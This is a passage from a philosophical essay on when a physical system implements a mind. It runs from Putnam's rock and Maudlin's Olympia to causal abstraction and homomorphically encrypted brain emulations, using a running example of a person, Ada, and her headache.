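The requirement of separate regions causes a problem for the many computers that use virtual memory, which moves data to wherever there is free space. A computer that ran Ada this way might have no fixed region for a given neuron, so it would fail a strict version of the test. Chalmers can't simply drop the requirement, because any system that ran the corresponding automaton without parts would then pass. He suggests a looser condition of independence, or a two-stage definition that follows the computer's own record of where it put the data.

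Sprevak objects that the proposal also blurs differences between ways of computing. A Turing machine has a head, which follows instructions, and a tape, which holds data. Chalmers translates both into entries in one long list, which erases the distinction. Sprevak thinks the distinction matters in computer science and cognitive science, and he also argues that the account fails to block the triviality arguments. The lost distinction could matter for Ada if her headache depends on how her brain organises its work. Losing it doesn't by itself mean that the rock implements a Turing machine, because the rock still fails to satisfy the less detailed description.

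Other philosophers limit the mapping in different ways. Jack Copeland objects that people construct Putnam's mappings when they already know what the program does. Peter Godfrey-Smith requires the physical states in a group to resemble one another. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) require that the exact physical state carry no more information about the rest of the computation than the program's state does. The warming rock fails their test because its temperature reveals whether this is the first 0 or the second. One can also limit how complicated the mapping may be. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) requires, among other things, a physically organised way to put information into the system and read it out, which a flying rock lacks.

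### Testing by intervention

A newer approach makes Chalmers's idea more precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from the view, which the triviality arguments have made common and which Sprevak surveyed in 2018, that implementation needs stricter conditions. They describe both the program and the physical system as sets of variables that affect one another. Setting a variable by hand, whatever would normally have fixed it, is an intervention. Let $L$ be the physical system and $H$ the program. Let $\tau$ translate physical states into program states and $\omega$ translate interventions. Then the system implements the program if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

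$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

In words, we get the same answer if we either change the system, let it run and translate the result, or translate the change first and then run the program. $H$ is then a causal abstraction of $L$, a simpler description that leaves out detail but gets causes and effects right.

One example is a small circuit that checks whether its first two inputs match, then whether its last two match, and finally whether these two answers agree. A neural network can implement this circuit by using a pair of internal units for each of the first two checks. To test whether a network does this, researchers can give the first pair the values it would have had for a different input and see whether the output changes as it would in the circuit. They can do this with artificial networks because they can change any unit.

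The definition still needs a rule about which translations to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes whether the first two inputs match and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It has no separate part for whether the last two inputs match, but the two values it computes determine this. If we count that derived value as a part, the second circuit translates exactly into the first. So causal abstraction excludes mappings that fit only one run, but it leaves open how freely we may redraw a system's parts. Chalmers tried to solve this problem with separate regions.

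In *Heads or Tails*, Simmons (2025) applies the same mathematics to simulation, and deliberately defines simulation relative to an observer. A language model simulates a coin toss for someone if that person's model of the coin is a causal abstraction of the language model. Two people with different models of the coin can therefore disagree about whether the language model simulates the toss without either being wrong. That seems reasonable for simulations, which people use for their own purposes, but it would be odd if whether Ada's head hurts depended on the observer.

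### Which programs does a world run?

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, offers a more ambitious proposal, drawn from work on how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs about a world that contains it. The paper describes agents whose hypotheses cover both the physical state of the world and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the world runs.

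The rough idea is that a world runs a program if the state of the world depends on the program's result. Suppose you don't know whether some distant digit of $\pi$ is 3 or 8. A computer that has just calculated the digit shows a 3 if it is 3 and an 8 if it is 8, while a rock next to the computer looks the same either way. Putnam's rock seems to fail this test for Ada's program too, because if the program had a different result, the rock would be the same and only the mapping would have to change.

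The test works only if the agent keeps a range of possibilities open without giving each a single probability. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform implies that more or less every program is always running, which makes the test trivial again. In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, one of its authors says that the strongest objection to the theory is an apparent conflict between human preferences and its monotonicity principle. Roughly, this principle prevents an agent from counting an extra running program as a loss, but most people would much rather nobody ran a simulation of torture.

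### How much triviality survives?

Putnam's theorem holds for the simple mapping account. It also holds under Chalmers's stricter conditions for automata without inputs, provided the system has a clock and a dial. It doesn't show that a rock runs anything as structured as Ada. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly argues that the triviality arguments threaten only views that treat computation as a formal mapping and ignore the mechanism. It notes that Lerchner (2026) goes further and holds that computation presupposes consciousness. A functionalist can therefore avoid the dilemma by requiring the right mechanism, but must then say what makes a mechanism right.

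Even when a system satisfies every counterfactual, some ambiguity remains about what it computes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of a device that computes AND or OR depending on who uses its output. The device produces a high voltage when both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise, so it computes AND if high means 1 and OR if high means 0. No test of the device can show which reading is correct. But this is much less worrying than Putnam's theorem, because the two readings differ only in their labels. A functionalist who already thinks Ada's headache survives a change of code can say it survives this relabelling too.

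Curtis-Trudel argues in *Computation in Context* (2024) that computational claims can be informative even if everything computes everything, as the theorem implies. The context makes a particular way of regarding a system salient, and it is far from trivial to say that the system runs a given program relative to that way of regarding it. This may be enough for cognitive scientists, who usually know which way of regarding a brain they have in mind. It helps less with Ada, since whether there is a headache shouldn't depend on the context in which someone describes a rock.

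The most defensible part of Putnam's argument concerns traces, the sequences of states that an automaton goes through as it runs a program. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by defending the weaker claim that every open system goes through such a trace over a limited time. Chalmers can accept this because he thinks a trace isn't enough for a mind. He compares it to a wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life. But his reply depends on states that the system never enters, and Tim Maudlin has questioned whether connections that a run never uses could affect what the run feels like. If they can't, functionalists need some other reason to deny that the rock has Ada's headache.

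## Does a mind need causes, or only the right states?

Ada's log lists every state her brain went through that morning, including the ones with the headache, but no state in the log causes the next. If experience depends only on which states occur and in what order, playing back the log should produce the pain again. If each state must also cause the next, the playback is only a detailed record of Ada's pain. The second view is probably more natural, but on a common understanding of causation, it makes Ada's headache depend on pieces of machinery that never move.

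### Output or process?

*The conscious tape*, a LessWrong post, describes two ideas that computational functionalists tend to switch between. The first is that consciousness is what a computation produces, so the algorithm and the machine don't matter. Since a computer can write any output onto a tape, the tape would then be conscious. The second is that consciousness is the computing itself. The post objects to the second idea that analyzing a computation means treating two methods as equivalent if they give the same output, so it would be strange if one had an extra effect that the other lacked.

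That objection seems too strong. Computer scientists often study the steps of a method, for example when they compare ways of sorting a list, and functionalists have always cared about what happens between input and output.

In the discussion below the post, one commenter imagines two tapes. Tape A has only the final answer, while Tape B has the whole history of the computation, like Ada's log. The commenter is comfortable calling Tape B conscious, because we would trace a thought through the log in the same way as through the machine. Another commenter objects that a full trace of a program isn't the program, but accepts that a machine replaying Tape B would reproduce the consciousness. This compromise is hard to defend, because the replay adds movement and timing but, as on the tape, its states don't cause one another.

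A third commenter considers a dormant machine that takes no input. Its state at step $N$ follows from its starting state and $N$, so the commenter asks whether leaving the machine off and counting upwards would be enough for consciousness. Someone replies that, by the same reasoning, a comatose patient would recover as soon as a doctor started a stopwatch.

The log has Ada's inner states but can't respond to anything new. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the opposite case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up everything said so far in a table of replies. If Ada's friend could say any of 10,000 words at each of 20 turns, the table would need $10^{80}$ entries for the last turn alone, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. The machine would answer sensibly if the friend offered juice, but no state inside it plays the role of Ada's headache. Chalmers worries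 that a theory that treats minds as automata without separate parts can't exclude such a table, and he finds it troubling that an infinite table might be as conscious as a person.

Functionalists therefore usually ask for both things: inner states like Ada's, and the right dependence of each state on earlier states and inputs.

### The laziest conscious machine

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) argues that this combination leads to a contradiction. He asks how little a machine could do while still running a program that is supposed to produce, say, a toothache. He finds it no easier to understand how neurons produce toothaches than how water pipes might, so he doesn't rely on the machine being made of strange materials. He sees no rational objection to a conscious machine that takes one step every thousand years and is disassembled for the other 999.

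His target is a set of three claims:

- *Sufficiency.* For any experience, there is some program and some content of the machine's memory such that every machine that runs the program on that memory has the experience.
- *Necessity.* A system has an experience only if we can describe it as carrying out a computation that isn't trivial.
- *Supervenience.* What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period. An object that never interacts with the system can't add an experience or take one away.

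Maudlin describes a machine for which these claims can't all be true. He names it Olympia, after the automaton a student falls in love with in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*.

1. Start with an ordinary machine, Klara, that runs the toothache program. Klara can be made of anything, but Maudlin imagines clockwork that may be as large as the solar system. Its memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0.
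2. Note which trough Klara visits at each step of one particular run, and rearrange the troughs so that the visits go from left to right. If Klara returns to an earlier trough, put a second trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same digit.
3. Replace Klara with a mechanical arm that travels along the row. It fills some troughs with a hose and knocks open the drains of others, making exactly the changes that Klara made. But it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. Like the playback of Ada's log, it reproduces one run and responds to nothing.
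4. Put a float in each trough, and latch it at the height the water should have when the arm gets there. The arm opens each latch as it passes. During this run the water is always at the expected height, so no float moves.
5. Beside each trough, place a complete copy of Klara in the state the original had reached at that point. Jam its gears with a wooden block, and chain the block to the float.

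Suppose the third trough should be full but is empty. Its float drops and pulls out the block, the arm stops, and the copy of Klara beside the trough continues the program. Olympia therefore does what the program requires whatever the troughs contain, so it meets the definition of running the toothache program even when every trough holds the expected digit and every copy of Klara stands still.

| Set-up | What moves during the run | Would it respond correctly to other contents? | Toothache, if the program is what matters |
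|---|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | The arm and the water | No | No |
| Olympia | The arm, the water and the latches | Yes | Yes |
| Olympia with a second block in every copy | The arm, the water and the latches | No | No |

The second and third rows contain the contradiction. The sufficiency claim implies that Olympia has a toothache. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara, without touching them. If a float pulled out a wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal. Olympia can no longer do what the program requires, so its toothache should disappear. Yet the metal touches nothing and the arm does exactly what it did before, so the supervenience claim implies that the toothache should stay.

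In Maudlin's second example, nobody adds anything. The chains rust over many runs until one day they would snap if a float pulled on them. The toothache should stop that day, although nothing else about the run changes.

One could answer that the metal does change the physical activity, because it changes what would have happened. Maudlin replies with a pinball machine in which the ball always starts the same way and takes the same path. Removing pins that the ball never comes near changes where a ball launched differently would go, but a physicist would explain this ball's path just as before.

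He then applies the point to brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in a person's brain during two periods and find exactly the same firing in both. They would surely infer that the person had the same experience twice. But suppose that, between the two recordings, someone cut a neural connection that played no part in either period. The brain would now respond differently to some inputs, so a strict computationalist would have to allow that the person was conscious the first time but not the second.

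### A film and a clockwork robot

Bruno Marchal independently made a similar argument in 1988, according to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a summary of Maudlin's paper written for an online discussion list. Marchal imagines a circuit that runs a dreaming mind by passing light between its gates. Someone films the circuit during a dream. When the same dream runs again, one gate fails, but a projector casts the film onto the circuit, so the other gates still get the light that the failed gate would have sent them. More gates fail, until none works and only the film is left.

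If no single failure ends the dream, then a film of the circuit dreams. Marchal takes this to be absurd, since a film computes nothing. Maudlin keeps supervenience, the idea that experience depends on physical activity, and gives up the computational theory. Marchal does the reverse. His choice leads towards minds that need no machine at all, through his universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program a little at a time.

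But unlike Maudlin's piece of metal, the film breaks the links between the parts. When it supplies a gate's light, that light no longer comes from the other gates. Maudlin makes the same criticism of the cartridges in Zuboff's story. Anyone who thinks such links matter can say that the dream fades as the film takes over, although the dreamer could never report the fading because the film also determines the reports.

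Bishop similarly analyzes a simple machine borrowed from Alan Turing, a wheel that clicks through three positions, one each second, unless a brake stops it. A full description must cover what happens with the brake on and with it off. But if we know the brake will stay off for seven seconds, we need only a list of positions: 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1.

Suppose a robot looks at a red square and has a vivid experience of red, and we know all its inputs in advance. Wherever its program branches, Bishop deletes a path that the robot won't take, until only a list of states is left, which a rock could also go through under Putnam's mapping. If the first robot sees red and the last one sees nothing, some deletion must have weakened the experience, even though the robot was never going to use the deleted path. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that if the first robot has experiences, so does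 every rock, and that functionalism therefore fails.

Chalmers replies that the deletions gradually destroy the robot's beliefs and other thinking, so it isn't surprising if its experience fades too. Bishop tries to answer this with the case of a broken camera. If the camera's link to the robot's memory jams on the red square, the robot can no longer respond to its surroundings, but its program runs as before and reads the same numbers, so its experience shouldn't change. Chalmers compares the robot whose camera is broken to a blind person, who could still think differently if different signals arrived. He compares the last robot to a body programmed in advance to go through a single series of brain states.

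Bishop's deletions also remove events that happen during the original run, not just unused paths. At each branch the original robot checks its input, which helps determine its next state, and Bishop replaces that check with a fixed step. Bishop could keep the checks and delete only the unused paths beyond them, but the robot would then still read its input at every step and look much less like a rock. Maudlin's argument doesn't have this weakness, because the metal between the gears changes nothing that happens during the run.

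### Replies to Maudlin

Eric Barnes denies that Olympia is computing. In *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), he argues that a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. The water in the troughs doesn't make Olympia's arm move, so the sufficiency claim doesn't apply to it. A computational theory of consciousness therefore remains possible.

Barnes's condition deals with Olympia, but a lot depends on what "active" means. A neuron often affects another by staying silent when firing would have inhibited the other. A wire in a computer can stay at 0 while the next gate depends on its being 0. Olympia's floats resemble such wires, in that the arm keeps going because no float moves. If silence counts as an active cause, the water in Olympia's troughs may be one too. If it doesn't, much of what an ordinary computer does may not count as computing.

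Klein's *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008) describes the conflict as one between activity and structure. Consciousness seems to depend on what a system does, while computation seems to depend on how it is built, including the parts it isn't using. His solution is to define computing by the dispositions of the material that changes during the run. A system can then run a program on some inputs without the machinery to handle all the others. On this definition, the metal between Klara's gears is irrelevant, but we can no longer find out what a system computes by asking what it would do with every possible input.

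Hardcastle also defends the computational theory in *Conscious Computations*. She argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the computations a machine actually carries out. Olympia and Klara follow the same program, but almost nothing that happens in Klara happens in Olympia, so a functionalist who cares about the actual steps has a reason to treat them differently.

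Chalmers is willing to say that unused abilities matter, though he grants that Maudlin's argument needs a longer answer. Elsewhere he adds that it is hard to see how any physical property could give rise to experience, so it shouldn't be much harder to accept that some of the relevant properties are abilities. This doesn't make the piece of metal seem any more relevant, but the evidence from brains may be less damaging to Chalmers than Maudlin thinks. Experience varies with neural activity, but a change in a brain's activity usually comes with a change in what the brain would do next, so the two are hard to separate.

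Maudlin's argument allows that a silicon brain or a brain of water pipes could be conscious, provided that pulses really pass between its parts as they do between neurons. He objects only to dropping the pulses and keeping just the facts about what would have happened. Functionalists wanted to look past behaviour to the causes that produce it, and in Olympia the idle copies of Klara produce nothing. So his argument threatens the claim that running the right program is enough for consciousness, but it doesn't support the idea that Ada's log has a headache.

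### Who lives in a marked history?

The machines so far, even Olympia, have gone through their states in order. In *Causal Universes*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) describes a world whose own events have no causal order. He starts from the Time-Turner in the Harry Potter novels, a necklace that takes its wearer back in time but doesn't let them change the past. A computer can't simulate such a world from start to finish, because it can't work out what happens at eight o'clock without knowing who arrives from nine, and it can't work out what happens at nine without knowing what happened at eight.

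Yudkowsky's small example uses the Game of Life, where a live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next tick. His world is a 4 by 4 grid that lasts three ticks. He adds one exception to the rules: at tick 2, the cell in the second row and second column takes its state from the same cell at tick 3.

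Suppose the world begins with three live cells in a row, with the special cell in the middle. At tick 2, the cells directly above and below the special cell are alive, and the two ends of the row are dead. The special cell now has two live neighbours, so it keeps the same state at tick 3. Its state at tick 3 in turn explains its state at tick 2, so it can be alive at both ticks or dead at both. If it is alive, the world ends with a row of three live cells, and if it is dead, the world ends empty. Both histories obey every rule, and the state of the world at tick 1 doesn't determine which one occurs.

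A computer can still find the lawful histories by trying them all. Each tick takes 16 bits, so a history takes 48, and there are

$$2^{48} = 281{,}474{,}976{,}710{,}656$$

candidates. At two billion a second, a computer would need about 39 hours to check them. It marks a history 1 if it obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't. Each of the 65,536 possible starting grids has one lawful history, or two if the special cell has exactly two live neighbours at tick 2. The checker therefore marks fewer than one history in two billion with a 1.

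Yudkowsky then imagines a vastly larger grid, with rules that allow people to evolve and travel in time. The list of all candidates includes histories of people who remember their journeys, but it also includes every other string of bits of that length, and printing it shouldn't bring anyone to life. The checker then puts a 1 next to the histories that follow the rules. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this makes those people's experiences real.

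The checker does more than attach labels, though. To check Ada's log, a computer would take $s_0$ and $x_0$, work out $f(s_0, x_0)$ and compare the result with the $s_1$ in the log. It would repeat this for each pair of states, and so compute every step of her morning. But it would take each starting state from the log, not from its own previous result, so the checks could run in any order, or on a thousand computers at once. Checking Ada's log hurts her if a single step of cause and effect is enough for a moment of headache, but may be harmless if a headache needs a longer chain of causes. The same question arises for the time travellers, whose histories a computer can check piece by piece but can't run from the beginning.

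Yudkowsky takes the fact that our world seems to have no Time-Turners as a hint that only causal worlds, in which each event follows from earlier events nearby, may be real or able to contain conscious beings. He thinks that worlds we can describe by consistent rules vastly outnumber causal ones. If every consistent world were real and could contain people, it would be surprising to find ourselves in a causal world. He wouldn't give the alternatives a probability of zero, since someone might still turn up with a Time-Turner.

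The hint is weaker than the comparison of numbers makes it seem. In the small example, the time loop less than doubles the number of lawful histories, so the vast majority of non-causal worlds must come from the number of possible rules. Most of those rules may produce nothing alive. Evolution and memory depend on the past leaving traces in the present, so observers might be rare in worlds without causal order even if such worlds are real.

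### What would count as a cause?

Egan replies to such proposals that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. If so, causes can't distinguish a conscious sequence of states from an unconscious one. This resembles David Hume's idea that we see one event follow another but never see any force that ties them together.

One can agree with much of this and still distinguish Ada from her log. A correlation needs more than one case, and the log contains a single sequence, so it can't show how $s_1$ varies with $s_0$. A computer that runs Ada can start from many states, and the later states will vary with the start as $f$ requires. Chalmers requires this regularity of a program's transitions. He compares it to gravity, which wouldn't be a law if it worked only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

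Egan could reply that the dust contains all those other runs too, scattered among its random events. But it also contains $s_0$ followed by every possible alternative to $s_1$. The regular pattern appears only if we select the events that fit it, and a different selection could give us any other pattern. In a computer, wires and memory connect the states whether or not anyone looks for Ada among them. To answer Egan, a theory of causation has to justify grouping some events together without relying on the pattern we hope to find.

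It also has to deal with Olympia. According to a simple version of David Lewis's theory, one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. This excludes the log and Marchal's film, and it allows a silent neuron to be a cause. But suppose neuron A sets off neuron B, and a third neuron would have set off B if A had failed. B would have fired without A, so the simple theory implies that A didn't cause B to fire, and an idle part has again changed the result.

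Other philosophers, including Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, look for a physical process that carries something such as energy from cause to effect. On their view, the metal between Klara's gears makes no difference to Olympia's toothache, because it carries nothing. But a silent neuron carries nothing either, and Ada's brain couldn't get from the question to "tea" unless many neurons stayed silent at the right moments.

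## Does it matter how hard a mind is to read from its machine?

An engineer can find Ada in a computer by following the layout of its memory, but someone using Putnam's method to find her in a rock has to know beforehand what she did that morning. Perhaps a system runs a mind only if the mind can be recovered from it by a simple or quickly computable mapping. This limit is appealing partly because it seems to exclude the rock without a theory of causes.

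### When the mapping does all the work

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates the idea with a waterfall. Much as with Putnam's rock, if we can label the water's starting and final states however we like, we can say that the waterfall turns chess positions into good moves.

But to use the waterfall to play chess, someone would have to convert the position on the board into a starting state of the water, and convert the final state back into a move. It is hard to see how anyone could write those conversions without solving the chess problem some other way. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, another program plays just as well without one, in about the same time and memory. If he is right, the conversions do all the chess computation.

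Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, face the same difficulty in their own definitions. They can count a problem among the hardest that a computer can solve in a reasonable time if all the others translate into it. They allow the translator only a tiny working memory, because a translator with a reasonable time to work could simply solve the original problem, and every problem would then count as one of the hardest. Aaronson thinks debates about minds need a similar rule, because a claim that one computation is equivalent to another means little unless the method of translation is too weak to do either computation itself.

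A mapping from a rock to Ada could do her computation itself in two ways. It could store her states, as Moravec's table does, but then it gets longer with every minute of her morning. Or it could contain her rule $f$, her starting state and the instruction "at tick 500, run Ada for 500 steps". That mapping stays short, but it takes longer to give later states. An ordinary memory layout has neither problem, since reading $s_{500}$ takes no longer than reading $s_1$. So a limit on mappings has to cover both their length and the time they take to run.

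### Computing on scrambled data

Encryption is the hard case for any such limit, because its whole purpose is to make something difficult to read. Suppose we encrypt single digits by adding 7 and keeping only the last digit of the result. The secret key is 7. An assistant who doesn't know the key can still add the encrypted numbers:

| | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | 7 |
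| Encrypted | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each encrypted number contains an extra 7, so their sum contains an extra 14. Subtracting 14 from 1 gives −13, which is 7 modulo 10. The assistant has added 3 and 4 without learning either number or the answer.

Encryption that allows calculations like this is called homomorphic. The toy version can't multiply. For example, 0 times 1 is 0, but multiplying their encrypted forms, 3 and 4, gives a number ending in 2, and the correction would depend on the original numbers. Craig Gentry found the first fully homomorphic scheme, which allows unlimited addition and multiplication. Those two operations are enough to carry out any computation. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, for example, then $xy$ is 1 only when both are, and $1-x$ swaps 0 and 1. Aaronson wrote in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* (2009) that Gentry's discovery might turn out to be the biggest breakthrough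 in cryptography in decades. Gentry's scheme uses randomness, so the same number looks different each time someone encrypts it. An earlier theorem had shown that a quantum computer could break any fully homomorphic scheme that doesn't use randomness.

Now let a computer run Ada this way. Write $F$ for the encrypted version of her rule $f$, $c$ for her scrambled state, $z$ for a scrambled input, and $D$ for decryption with the key. Then

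$$D(F(c, z)) = f(D(c), D(z)).$$

As *Representation biases* (2025) explains, every step of such a computation produces a scrambled state that decrypts to the matching state of the original. The machine's memory looks like random digits to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can encrypt the friend's question about juice, let the machine work out Ada's reply, and decrypt it. The key holder does very little of the computation, so the encrypted computer passes the test that the waterfall fails.

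Aaronson's student Andy Drucker asked whether the computer would still produce someone's experiences if the only key were in another galaxy and nobody nearby could tell the computer's states from noise.

### Untorture

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 talk he labelled as entertainment, Aaronson discusses Drucker's case along with simulations that run backwards. A quantum computer could simulate a brain by applying a reversible operation $U$, then clear its memory by applying the inverse, $U^{-1}$. The brain might have its experiences a second time during the reversal, or it might never have any, since the two operations cancel out.

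Aaronson explores the idea that a conscious system must take part in the arrow of time by continually turning microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records that can't be undone. He has no convincing argument for this, but he likes how many puzzles it would solve. If he is right, the perfectly reversible simulation would have no experiences. An encrypted brain that met the condition might be impossible, because the fluctuations it amplified would arrive unencrypted and leak information.

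The idea also implies that a reversible simulation has no experiences, even if it eloquently begs for its life. Aaronson replies that its torturer could always run it backwards and "untorture" it, leaving no trace. He also doubts that words like "kill" keep their usual meaning for something that anyone can restore. This reply is more convincing about killing than about pain. If the torture hurt at the time, reversing it would remove the memory and the damage, but whether it would remove the pain is much less clear.

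A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* imagines a simulated woman who gives off waste heat into a sealed simulated room. Later, a quantum coin toss determines whether the heat escapes into space, which makes her past irreversible, or the computer runs everything backwards. Her life before the toss is the same either way, so it would be odd if the toss determined whether she had been conscious. Aaronson accepts that one might have to look billions of years ahead to know whether a system met his condition. The commenter suggests instead that local irreversibility is enough, in which case the woman was conscious before the toss whichever way it landed.

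### From a lost key to a choice about reality

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that an encrypted mind probably does have experiences, and that this creates a problem for physicalism, the view that physical facts are all the facts there are. In condensed form, the argument goes:

1. Let $P$ be the possible physical states of the universe, $M$ the possible states of the minds in it, and $R$ the possible states of reality as a whole, which may include more than physics can detect.
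2. The same physical state always comes with the same mental states. So there is a function $h$ from $P$ to $M$, though perhaps no computer could calculate it quickly.
3. A computer that emulates a brain can be conscious.
4. Some homomorphic scheme is secure against every computer that physics allows, including quantum computers.
5. An encrypted emulation is still conscious when the key is close by. A company that encrypted its emulated workers would still get their work, perhaps including papers about consciousness. Taylor doubts that it could get all this without any experience having occurred.
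6. Moving the key a centimetre further away changes nothing, and enough such moves take it a light year away.
7. Destroying the key at that distance changes nothing either, since the emulation can't detect what happens there.
8. The encrypted mind therefore knows something, such as what it seems to see, that nobody could work out from the physical state in a reasonable time.

Taylor then sets out three paths. On path A, nobody could efficiently work out what the mind experiences, even with complete knowledge of reality. On path B, reality has more computing power than physics does, much as our universe has enough computing power to break the codes of creatures living inside the Game of Life. On path C, reality contains extra information, perhaps about large-scale patterns, that would let an ordinary computer read the mind. Taylor finds path A the least intuitive, and points out that path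 B or C would make strict physicalism false.

Anyone who accepts step 5 will find steps 6 and 7 hard to reject. Another commenter in the 2014 discussion imagines an office where each worker carries the only key to an encrypted mind. Two of these minds have the same design and are partway through the same problem when water ruins one worker's key. The worker can no longer prove that the mind is conscious, but it would be strange if ruining the key had ended its experiences.

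The last step drew more objections. J Bostock, a commenter on the post, thinks path A is the most intuitive, because we never had reason to expect that someone who knew a brain's physical state could efficiently compute the brain's contents. Taylor replies that path A makes a stronger claim, that even an observer who knows all of reality would fail.

Another commenter compares the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks to someone, even if nobody could efficiently calculate its appearance from the positions of the particles. We don't conclude from this that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor isn't sure the calculation is hard, and thinks any explanation has to cover both cases.

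Taylor says efficiency matters so much because experiences presumably come from some process. If we see the result of a hard computation, such as a newly mined bitcoin, we assume the computation happened somewhere. So if getting from the physical state to the experience takes an enormous calculation, where does that calculation happen?

That question seems to confuse having an experience with finding out about it. The encrypted computer goes through every step of Ada's morning. This takes more computation than an ordinary simulation, but the computer never searches for the key. Only an outsider who wants to know what Ada feels has to do that. Ada doesn't need to decrypt anything, just as she doesn't need to decode her own neurons to notice a headache. So a physicalist can take path A fairly comfortably, provided that the physical facts can settle the mental facts even if no one could quickly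 work out the second from the first.

### One calculation, two people

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same technology. Their scheme hides a bit $x$ in a number $x + pq$, where the prime $p$ is the key and $q$ is any nonzero whole number. To decrypt, one divides by the key and keeps the remainder. But a number leaves remainders for other keys too:

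| Encrypted number | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

Both readings stay correct after calculation. Multiplying 10 by 16 gives 160, which decrypts to 1 with key 3 and 0 with key 5, the correct products of the hidden bits. So one scrambled file can encrypt two videos, such as one of a person asking for someone's name and one of a cat playing with yarn. A computer that simulates a human viewer can process the file once, and the result decrypts to a proper reaction to either video, depending on the key.

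Suppose that systems that behave alike have the same experiences. Then the run should feel like hearing the question under one decryption and like watching the cat under the other. If the experience depends only on the program and its input, the same run would have to be both experiences. If it also depends on how someone produced the file, it is unclear which history gives which experience, because a random number generator might have produced the same file. Wegloop and Vach conclude that no program can reliably reproduce a particular person's experience.

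They admit that their scheme isn't secure. A commenter in the 2014 discussion said that computing in the secure schemes known at the time required a public key tied to the secret one. Their result may therefore not carry over to those schemes. But the argument needs only two good readings of one run, and neither has to be secret.

The obvious reply is that the run has both experiences. Each number in the file gives one remainder when divided by 3 and one when divided by 5, and whoever prepared the file had to put both videos into it. The computer is therefore doing two calculations at once with the same numbers. Wegloop and Vach consider this reply but think it leads to experiences everywhere. They say we could pick out measurable details of a shaken box of sand that match a video at the start and the viewer's reaction a moment later. They calculate that if there are twice as many details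 to choose from as the match requires, the wait for a match shrinks towards zero as the files get longer.

The sand works only because any mapping is allowed. If the video and the reaction each take a million bits, a random list of details would match both roughly once in $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ attempts. Describing a list that works would therefore take about two million bits, as many as writing out both files, so the sand contributes nothing. The keys 3 and 5, by contrast, each take a few bits and work for files of any length.

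### A key that nobody can find

So it matters whether the limit requires someone to be able to find the mapping, or only requires a suitable mapping to exist.

| Required mapping | Putnam's rock | Encrypted Ada, key kept | Encrypted Ada, key destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mapping | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Short and quick, and someone could find it | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Short and quick, even if nobody could find it | Fails | Passes | Passes |

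Vanessa Kosoy defends something close to the second row. Aaronson describes the case in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* and credits it to Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, which lets her encrypt but not decrypt. She uploads her brain, encrypts the upload with the same key, and runs it so that it reads the emails. Inside the encryption, she seems to see them in plain text, but she could never get the contents back out in a reasonable time.

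Kosoy comments that Alice would see nothing. On the theory Kosoy developed with Appel, the computer runs Alice only if, as far as she can tell, the program's result makes a difference to the world. Alice can't predict how her choices would change the scrambled memory, so from her perspective the computer isn't running her. Kosoy makes a possible exception if Alice knows the secret key. But then whether she has any experiences inside could depend on whether she learned the key beforehand, even if she never used it. That may be a reasonable rule for what Alice should expect given what she knows, but it is a strange way to settle whether anyone is in pain.

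*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) avoids this dependence on an observer by requiring the relevant computation to be an intrinsic property of the physical system. It compares systems by their complete future behaviour. But Encrypted Ada's behaviour is a stream of scrambled digits, so someone applying the idea to her would still have to decide whether to decrypt that stream before comparing her with the original.

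The third row gives the verdicts most functionalists would probably want, and it makes accidental extra minds very unlikely. If a key has 10,000 bits and Ada's brain state has 86 billion, the possible keys can turn a given scrambled state into at most $2^{10{,}000}$ of the $2^{86{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible brain states. Taylor makes a similar point to a commenter who worries about second readings, replying that almost all short keys would produce noise.

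This protection disappears as keys get longer. If every digit of a message has its own key, the scrambled digits 0 and 1 can stand for any two digits. Somewhere between a 10,000-bit key and a key as long as Ada's whole morning, the mapping itself starts to supply Ada, and there is no obvious place to draw the line. We can accept borderline cases of running a program, but it is harder to make sense of a headache that is borderline because of the length of a key. One commenter in the 2014 discussion suggests that an encrypted mind is always conscious but has less measure the longer its key is.

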